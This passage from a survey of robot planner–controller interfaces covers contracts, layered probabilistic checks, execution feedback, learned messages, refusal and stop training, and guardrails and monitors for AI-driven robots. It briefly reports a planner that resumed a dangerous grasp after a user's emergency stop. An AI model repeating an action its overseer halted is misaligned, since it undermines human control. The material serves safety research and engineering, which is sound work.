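| Resources | The module has sole use of the arm | None | 2 of 4 |
| Permissions | The robot may come within 0.5 m of a person | No documented bugs | No documented bugs |
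| Recovery | After three failed grasps, call a person | None | 0 of 2 |
| Version | The arm's driver is version 3.0 or later | 6 of 18 | 5 of 7 |

The checker predicted 10 of 32 bugs in ROS 1 (31%) and 10 of 16 in ROS 2 (63%). Conventional checks, which compare message types, communication settings or version numbers, predicted at most 6% and 19%, respectively. The checker accepted all 16 ROS 2 cases after the researchers removed the mismatch, but it wrongly rejected one of six real repairs.

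Conventional checks can miss the resource bugs because the programs involved may all use the correct message type, as they did in one simulation. A robot that received speed commands from one program moved 0.37 to 0.77 metres in four seconds. When a second program sent commands to the same wheels, it moved 0.02 to 0.08 metres.

Qin and colleagues wrote the contracts themselves from published interfaces, already knowing about the bugs. To check for bias, they had an AI agent reconstruct the relevant fields without knowing what had gone wrong. Three cases failed this check, and correcting them lowered the ROS 2 score from 71% to 62%. The agent's versions supported the remaining predictions. The bugs come from ordinary robot software, so they don't show how often language-model planners and controllers clash.

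The permission and recovery fields relate most closely to safety, but neither has this kind of support. There were no documented permission bugs to predict, and the checker missed both recovery bugs in ROS 2. Recovery conflicts tend to appear only while the robot is running. For example, a grasping module may retry with more force after a failure while the navigation module expects the robot to retreat. Qin and colleagues include both fields because safety standards and access-control systems call for them.

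On the coffee errand, these two fields would specify how close the robot may come to the toddler and what it should do after stopping. The evidence for *ECM Contracts* mostly concerns resources and software versions, so it is little help in judging whether the contracts would prevent a scald. The checker also assumes that every entry is true.

### Bounding the mismatch between planner and controller

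A planner works in steps, while the robot moves continuously between them. *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (Takayama, Iovine and colleagues, 2026) gives each layer a contract that allows for this difference. Its planner uses model predictive control (MPC) with a simplified model of the system to choose a new target at regular intervals.

| Layer | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
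| Planner | The measured state differs from its prediction by at most a fixed amount | Successive targets are not too far apart, and the system approaches its goal |
| Controller | Disturbances are limited, and successive targets are not too far apart | The system always stays in a safe region and gets close to each target before the next one arrives |

For the two contracts to connect, the interval between targets must be at least as long as the controller needs to settle. Suppose a controller can settle within 5 centimetres of a new target in 1.5 seconds, and the planner tolerates a mismatch of 8 centimetres. If the planner waits at least 1.5 seconds, the controller's error leaves 3 centimetres for other errors in the simplified model. If the planner measures after one second, the robot may still be 20 centimetres away, and the planner's guarantee no longer applies.

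The two layers depend on each other, but Takayama and colleagues avoid a circular argument by going through the intervals in order. Each target depends only on the latest measurement, and the controller's movement until the next measurement depends on that target. If both contracts hold in one interval, the planner's assumption holds at the start of the next.

The controller keeps the system in the safe region whatever target the planner sends, so safety requires less of the planner than progress does. If the planner can't find a plan, it repeats its last target, and the system stays safe but may not reach its goal.

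A component called a reference governor makes this possible. It gives the controller an intermediate target and moves that target towards the planner's at a rate that depends on the remaining safety margin. When no margin remains, the intermediate target stops. Takayama and colleagues prefer a reference governor to a safety filter that alters motor commands, because the filter changes how the system follows its target and can invalidate the planner's prediction.

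The test case is a simulated battery and supercapacitor, with no robot or language model. The contract would be hard to use on the coffee errand for two reasons. It needs a numerical prediction to compare the controller with, and "take the coffee to Ana" doesn't contain one. The safe region is also fixed in advance. An engineer could limit tilt to six degrees on every errand, but a planner that discovered the mug was full couldn't tighten the limit for that errand alone.

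### Chained probabilities

No one can guarantee that a language model will always interpret an instruction correctly, so a contract may have to state a probability instead. In the position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose three layers of checks. In their example, a caregiver asks a care robot to visit three rooms, bring water if someone needs it, and not disturb anyone during rest periods.

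1. The user layer checks the plan against the request, the rules and ethical limits before the robot observes its surroundings. It rejects a plan to enter a room during a rest period.
2. The operational layer checks whether current conditions are ones in which the robot has approval to act. It blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way and lowers the speed limit in a dim corridor.
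3. The functional layer controls the motion. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the arm's force during a handover.

Each layer's guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption. The upper layers also pass down numerical limits and forbidden zones. When limits differ, the strictest applies, and a zone that any layer forbids stays forbidden. The motion controller can therefore receive a precaution without the reason for it.

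The probability that the whole system is safe is:

`P(user layer succeeds) × P(operational succeeds, given user) × P(functional succeeds, given both)`

With the illustrative figures, the probability that all three layers succeed is `0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857`. The second and third figures apply only to cases in which the earlier layers succeeded. If an engineer knows only the layers' overall success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the guaranteed minimum is `0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.770`. Multiplying those rates gives 0.787, but that is correct only if the layers fail independently.

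It is hard to make up for a weak layer by improving the others. If the operational layer's success rate falls to 0.75, the guaranteed minimum drops to 0.62, and raising the other two rates to 0.99 restores it only to 0.73. Even a rate of 0.857 would mean that about one errand in seven was unsafe, which is far too many for a task such as carrying hot coffee past a toddler.

The formula is exact, but the numbers it needs are hard to get. An engineer needs records of many runs that show whether each layer did its job, and has to measure the later layers on runs where the earlier ones succeeded. Standard statistical guarantees assume independent samples, but each step a language model takes depends on the previous ones. One model may also serve several layers and fail in all of them at once. If a developer updates the model, the engineer has to measure the rates again. Bensalem and colleagues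 list these as open problems and don't claim that the figures could certify a real robot.

They also argue that any adequate system needs at least these three layers, because the information for each check becomes available at a different time. That is a good reason to repeat checks as the robot learns more. But on the coffee errand, the plan's meaning depends on the circumstances. Carrying coffee to Ana is a harmless plan until the robot sees the toddler, so the operational layer also has to work out what the plan means with the toddler present.

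### Facts that no contract contains

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) say that an interface contract should specify units, coordinate systems, the meaning of each term, how long the information is valid, how uncertain it is, where it came from and how to treat unknown observations. Such a contract would preserve much of the information that goals, weights and paths leave out.

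Assume-guarantee contracts are not enough to ensure safety if the interface fails to preserve the meanings they rely on. Suppose the planner estimates that a mug is probably empty, and the interface software records this as `contents=empty`, dropping the uncertainty. If the mug contains coffee, the controller can spill it on a toddler while still satisfying its contract for empty mugs.

A contract preserves only the information that someone has formalised. The quotient can add a turning limit to the controller's contract because an engineer wrote that limit into the camera's contract. If every contract describes the mug only as a solid object of a certain weight, the quotient will contain nothing about hot liquid. Similarly, a contract can make an interface decision-sufficient only for the situations that someone thought to describe.

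A language model could suggest missing conditions, but Zheng and colleagues note that a specification it generates can be consistent and still fail to capture what people intended.

Experienced engineers miss things too. After trial runs, Damera and colleagues had to correct four of the limits in their contracts before judging any controller. In another experiment, the language model wrote the perception code instead of the controller. The code's first live run revealed a case the tests had left out, a missing reading from the laser scanner. The researchers added the case to the tests, the model rewrote its code, and the robot then met its requirements in all 30 runs.

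## Execution feedback and learned interfaces

Some facts missing from a contract can be discovered only once the robot is moving. If the controller reports them, the planner can still change the plan. A more radical approach drops the fixed message and instead learns, during training, what to pass from the planner to the motors.

### What has to come back

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (Hofmann, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which the upper layer sends an action to the lower layer, which reports whether it succeeded. If the robot drops an object while trying to grasp it, and the controller has no skill for picking things up from the floor, only the planner can find another solution. To do that, the planner needs information about what happened.

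A message that says only "failed" omits the cause of the failure. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may be out of date, the grasp may not suit the cup, or the movement may have come too late. Looking again would help in the first case but not in the second, where the robot needs a different grasp. A planner that receives only "failed" has to respond to all three in the same way.

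On the coffee errand, more useful reports might look like this:

| What happened | Report | What the planner could do |
|---|---|---|
| A precondition failed | The gripper is already holding a spoon | Put the spoon down first |
| The safety filter stepped in | The distance rule has stopped the robot in front of the toddler | Take the route past the window |
| An assumption changed | Ana has left the sofa | Look for her |
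| A measurement contradicts the plan | `mug1` weighs as much as an empty mug | Check whether it is the right mug |

A "succeeded" status can also leave out information. The result of a `NavigateToPose` goal has fields for an error code and a message, but none for recording that a safety filter slowed the robot ten times on the way to Ana.

Some systems already send fuller reports. In *Cybo-Waiter* (2026), a humanoid robot's planner receives the current subtask, its status, the conditions that failed and some diagnostic measurements. Replanning starts when a precondition doesn't hold, a subtask fails, or the measurements are too unreliable to determine either. The software can try small repairs first, such as looking from another angle or adjusting the gripper. The safety checker in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) returns the constraints that apply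 and a corrected plan, instead of only accepting or rejecting the original.

A planner can sometimes infer why an action failed. *LERa* (2025) gives a vision-language model a camera image, the instruction, the plan and the failed action, but not the reason it failed. The model replanned successfully in 15 of 18 trials. This should work when the cause is visible in the image, such as a slice of pizza that has fallen on the floor. An image wouldn't show that a safety filter had blocked the movement.

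### Mobipick and Valdemar

In *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026) gave a planner feedback as it directed two robots. Mobipick is an indoor robot with wheels and an arm, and Valdemar is a farm robot, tested only in simulation. The planner, OpenAI's o3 model, writes a short plan, then repeatedly reads a summary of the robot's surroundings, orders one action and checks for unexpected events. Each action returns a success message or a brief error, such as an unreachable position. Lima and colleagues consider these error messages critical because without them the model may invent plausible but wrong causes for a failure.

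They ran seven experiments and describe what happened without giving success rates. In one, Mobipick had to move a box containing a multimeter from table 3 to table 2. It was not allowed to put anything on a table it hadn't inspected, and inspecting a table while holding the full box would have tipped the multimeter out. The model correctly inspected table 2 before fetching the box. Like the coffee errand, the task involved a precaution that depended on what the robot was carrying.

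In another experiment, a user asked for a tool to "screw with". The model chose a screwdriver, but the planned grasp would have driven the arm into the table, so the user pressed the emergency stop. The planner received the stop as an event and waited, but once the user released the stop, the robot went for the screwdriver again. It changed its plan only when the user asked for the power drill. The stop signal may have lost information in the same way as a bare "failed", since it showed that the arm couldn't move but apparently not why the user had stopped it.

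The planner can check for events only between actions. If Valdemar's battery runs low just after a drive begins, the robot may keep moving away from its charging station until the drive ends. On the coffee errand, a toddler who stood up two seconds into a 15-second `move` would go unreported for another 13 seconds. The model also checked for events irregularly, despite several changes to the prompt. A newer model might check more reliably, but it would still have to wait for the action to finish unless engineers made the robot's skills interruptible.

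### Irreversible actions on a simulated moon

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, use reports from the robot to decide which of the planner's proposals may go ahead. Their simulated rover repairs equipment and delivers cargo at a lunar base, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as planner. The software records each relevant fact as true, false or undecided. After an action, sensor measurements mark each expected effect as verified, refuted or unverified, and an unverified effect leaves the fact undecided. The planner's own statements can't change the record. The software then applies two rules:

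- A reversible action may go ahead unless the record shows that one of its preconditions is false. A wrong guess should cost only time.
- An irreversible action may go ahead only if the record shows that every precondition is true. If any is undecided, the rover first takes the cheapest set of measurements that would settle it.

In one mission, a power unit has failed and the only working spare parts are inside units that are still switched on. Removing a part does permanent damage to its connector, so the rover needs permission from Earth, which takes about five minutes to get. The software treats the permission as another precondition and blocks the removal until permission arrives.

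The table compares these rules with a simpler one that allows any action unless a precondition is known to be false. The researchers inserted some of the risky proposals, but under the stricter rules the model made 19 of the 23 in normal operation.

| | Simpler rule | Huang and colleagues' rules |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 36 | 58 |
| Irreversible actions proposed with an undecided precondition | 21 | 23 |
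| Carried out without settling it | 21 | 0 |
| Hazardous, because a precondition was in fact false | 8 | 0 |

The system also completed 20 of 21 runs on seven missions with faults or obstacles that the base's standard procedures didn't cover. Two conventional systems that used those procedures completed none of the seven. After engineers saw six of the problems and rewrote the procedures, one conventional system completed four of them and the other completed six.

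Huang and colleagues prove that no planner can make the rover take an irreversible action whose precondition is false, provided that the measurements are correct. They then varied the share of wrong sensor readings in a simplified simulation. They found no hazardous actions when up to 2% of readings were wrong, two in 1,000 trials at 5%, and four at 10%. The error rate in the full simulation was 0.72%.

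The proof also depends on how engineers classify the actions. Picking up and placing objects normally count as reversible, but the rover dropped something in 10 of 196 attempts. In five runs the planner stopped because an item had ended up where no skill could retrieve it. On the coffee errand, an engineer would have to classify carrying a full mug near a child as irreversible because a spill could scald the child, even though `move` looks reversible because the robot can always drive back.

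### Hazards that are too fast

A typical planner call in the lunar study took 16.1 seconds, and the calls in a typical run added up to 744 seconds. The simulated mission clock paused during these calls, so the reported mission times exclude them. One kind of fault returned 30 seconds after the rover reset the equipment, and another returned after 3 seconds. A real rover could complete one typical call before the first kind returned, but would not have time for one before the second. The rules for irreversible actions only stop the rover from acting too early, so they hold however slow the planner is but don't protect against problems that get worse while the rover waits.

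The same comparison applies to the coffee errand. The table uses illustrative distances and speeds for a robot that is assumed to be able to interrupt its current action immediately.

| Event | Time available | With a 3-second call | With a 16-second call |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chair blocks the route, and the robot can safely wait | Minutes | In time | In time |
| The toddler, 4 m away, approaches the 1-metre limit at 0.5 m/s | 6 s | In time | Too late |
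| The toddler, 3 m away, approaches it at 1 m/s | 2 s | Too late | Too late |
| The mug slips from a height of 0.9 m | 0.4 s | Too late | Too late |

Replanning can deal with blocked routes, changed destinations and other problems that leave the robot somewhere safe to wait, but not with slips, sudden approaches or unexpected contact. For those, the controller or safety filter needs a fallback prepared in advance, such as the landing sites that FORTRESS stores.

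### Learned messages

Hi Robot replaces the fixed vocabulary with ordinary language. A vision-language model breaks the user's request into short instructions, and a learned policy turns each instruction and the current camera images into motion. The planner could write "carry the full mug slowly and keep it upright" even if no one had defined a term for tilt. People can read the instruction, but the policy will follow it only if training has connected those words to slower, steadier movement. COMPASS's policy, for example, failed every trial with language subgoals.

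A subgoal can also lose a prohibition. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes a system in which a small vision-language model rewrites each prohibition as a positive command. "Place any food except the chips on the plate" might become "place the hamburger on the plate". If the policy reaches for the chips by mistake, nothing in its instruction marks them as forbidden.

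Helix replaces the words with numbers. According to *Leap-VLA* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model passes a single fixed-size vector to an 80-million-parameter policy. The policy acts on each vector between 22 and 29 times before the next one arrives. No engineer decides what the numbers stand for. If the people who demonstrated the task moved more carefully with fuller mugs, the vector could come to represent how full a mug is. But an engineer couldn't tell by looking at the vector whether it contained information about the toddler.

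Learned messages can lose detail and go out of date, just as written ones do. *V-Link* (2026) finds that the action module has limited access to information about shapes, distances and meaning when it receives only the output of the large model's last layer. In *Fast-in-Slow* (2025), the fast part also receives its own camera images, depth measurements and robot state. *Leap-VLA* gives the fast part the large model's full stored context instead of one vector, and a measure of how old that context is.

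A single VLA policy has no separate message to read. π0.5, a widely used policy, joins a vision-language model with about 3 billion parameters to an action module with 300 million. The action module can draw on the larger model's internal representations at every layer. But *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) points out that these representations are its only access to the scene and the instruction. The interface is now inside the network, and it can still lose information. Training can also damage knowledge already in the larger model. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, describes a remedy called knowledge insulation, which stops errors in the new action module from changing the language model while both are being trained.

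### Whether the precaution reaches the motion

A precaution may still have no effect on what the robot does when there is no visible interface between planner and controller. Li and colleagues tested this with instructions that contained an exclusion, counting a run as successful only if the robot did the task and respected the exclusion. The model π0.5 succeeded in 2.6% of simulated runs and 12.4% of real ones. After the researchers added small layers that changed how the model represented the instruction and the objects mentioned in it, success rose to 88.5% in simulation and 88.8% on the real robot.

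The action module was unchanged, so the robot already had the necessary skills but lacked a representation of the exclusion in a form that module could use. But the added layers learned from a particular set of exclusions, so the result doesn't show that the robot would respect an unfamiliar one.

*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) found that the purpose of a request had even less effect in five simulated kitchen tasks. π0.5 completed the task in 97.1% of runs when the instruction gave a harmless reason and in 95 to 97% when it gave a harmful one. Harmful intent was also harder to detect in the model's internal activity after robot training than before, although the information may have survived in a form that the study's simple detector couldn't pick up.

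Policies do respond to some changes in their instructions. Wulff and Cangelosi changed instructions for two policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and measured the effect on the predicted actions. Reversing a direction, such as left and right, or deleting the instruction had a strong effect, while using more general wording or naming an object that wasn't in the scene had comparatively little. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) finds that altered instructions can make a policy switch to another task from its training, even if the user didn't ask for that task. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), policies tended to fall back on the task they had learned for a familiar scene.

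*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) offers a mathematical explanation. Let `a` be the action, `l` the instruction and `v` the camera image:

`information that l adds about a, given v ≤ uncertainty about l, given v`

If the scene almost determines the instruction, the instruction can add almost nothing to the policy's predictions, so training does little to make the policy use it. Suppose that in scenes that otherwise look alike, one training instruction in a hundred includes "slowly". The uncertainty about that word is about 0.08 bits, so ignoring it can worsen the policy's action predictions by at most that much on average. Rare precautions get lost in training because they barely affect the average error, just as rare hazards get lost in averages.

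Making the model write out its reasoning may not help. *RoboSemanticBench* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model first worked out the answer in words and then passed eight internal vectors to the action module. The robot still didn't reliably target the correct object.

### Training the policy to refuse or stop

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) compare tasks that need almost the same movement but differ in danger, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. They first trained policies only on safe tasks. As the policies improved at these, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. The researchers then added training examples in which the robot turned back before completing a dangerous task. The table shows how often π0 completed each kind of task on a real arm, with harmless stand-ins for the people and hazards.

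| | Safe version | Dangerous version |
|---|---|---|
| Handing something to a baby, trained on safe tasks | 89% | 82% |
| The same, with refusal training | 83% | 0% |
| Average of five tasks, trained on safe tasks | 46.0% | 39.6% |
| The same, with refusal training | 47.4% | 0.4% |

Refusal training worked on these tasks. It was less reliable in simulation, where most of the remaining failures occurred when the safe and dangerous versions of a task looked alike. Chen and colleagues also show why a failed task is weak evidence of caution. Before refusal training, π0 completed 33% of the simulated dangerous tasks but came close to completing 61%. In many of the other runs, it was too clumsy to finish.

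Refusing a task at the start differs from stopping it halfway. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an ordinary policy begin a forbidden task, then handed control to a policy trained not to do it. Their own method, SAFI, teaches the robot to stop moving and keep its gripper as it is.

| Policy that takes over | Finished the forbidden task | Dropped something or had another incident |
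|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 99.7% | 12.1% |
| Trained to respond differently inside the network (RMU) | 50.6% | 14.4% |
| Trained to return to its starting position | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| SAFI | 1.3% | 0% |

SAFI kept most of the robot's other skills, with success rates of 96.9% and 93.1% on permitted tasks in two of the test sets. But each trained policy gives up one task that the developers chose in advance, and the method applies only where holding still is safe. SAFI therefore doesn't suit the coffee errand, because carrying coffee is normally allowed and stopping near the toddler may not be safe.

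### The case for separate guardrails

These results support part of the case for building safety into the model, an approach that Kim and colleagues defend but conclude is not sufficient. Training can shift a model's behaviour across many situations, and if safety is an aim from the beginning, the model may learn internal representations that encode danger. A trained policy can also respond to differences that no engineer has described, and it can learn how to stop as well as when. It avoids the delay of having another large model check each decision.

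Kim and colleagues reply that even a well-trained model will meet hazards unlike those in its training, partly because real-world data rarely include catastrophic failures. If all the safeguards are inside the model, nothing outside it can block an unsafe action. They argue that every plan and command must pass through guardrails that engineers can test and update separately from the model. *VLSA* (2025) similarly argues that training a policy with penalties makes unsafe behaviour less likely but does not enforce a limit while the robot is working.

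The reply is convincing for dangers that a robot can measure. A limit on speed or force applies even if the policy misinterprets the instruction, and engineers can test it without examining the network. The reply is weaker for hazards that depend on meaning, because the guardrail then needs its own model to recognise them. Chen and colleagues tried a vision-language model as an outside judge. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in their test but none of the property hazards, which involve losing or damaging someone's belongings. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such a judge may be slow, and that it may share training data with the policy and make the same mistakes. They argue from worked examples, not experiments, so they show why training alone can't guarantee safety but not how much safety a guardrail would add.

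The choice of interface also affects what a guardrail can check. Kim and colleagues want monitors to read explicit information, such as candidate plans, paths and commands, and to use hidden vectors only if the designers expose them. They also warn against reducing the monitors' findings to "lossy scalar scores". If the planner passes the controller a hidden vector, a guardrail can still check the instruction and the motor commands, but there is no readable plan between them. To find out whether the vector carries a precaution, an engineer has to test the robot's behavior, for instance by giving it the same errand with a full mug and an empty one and measuring whether it moves differently.
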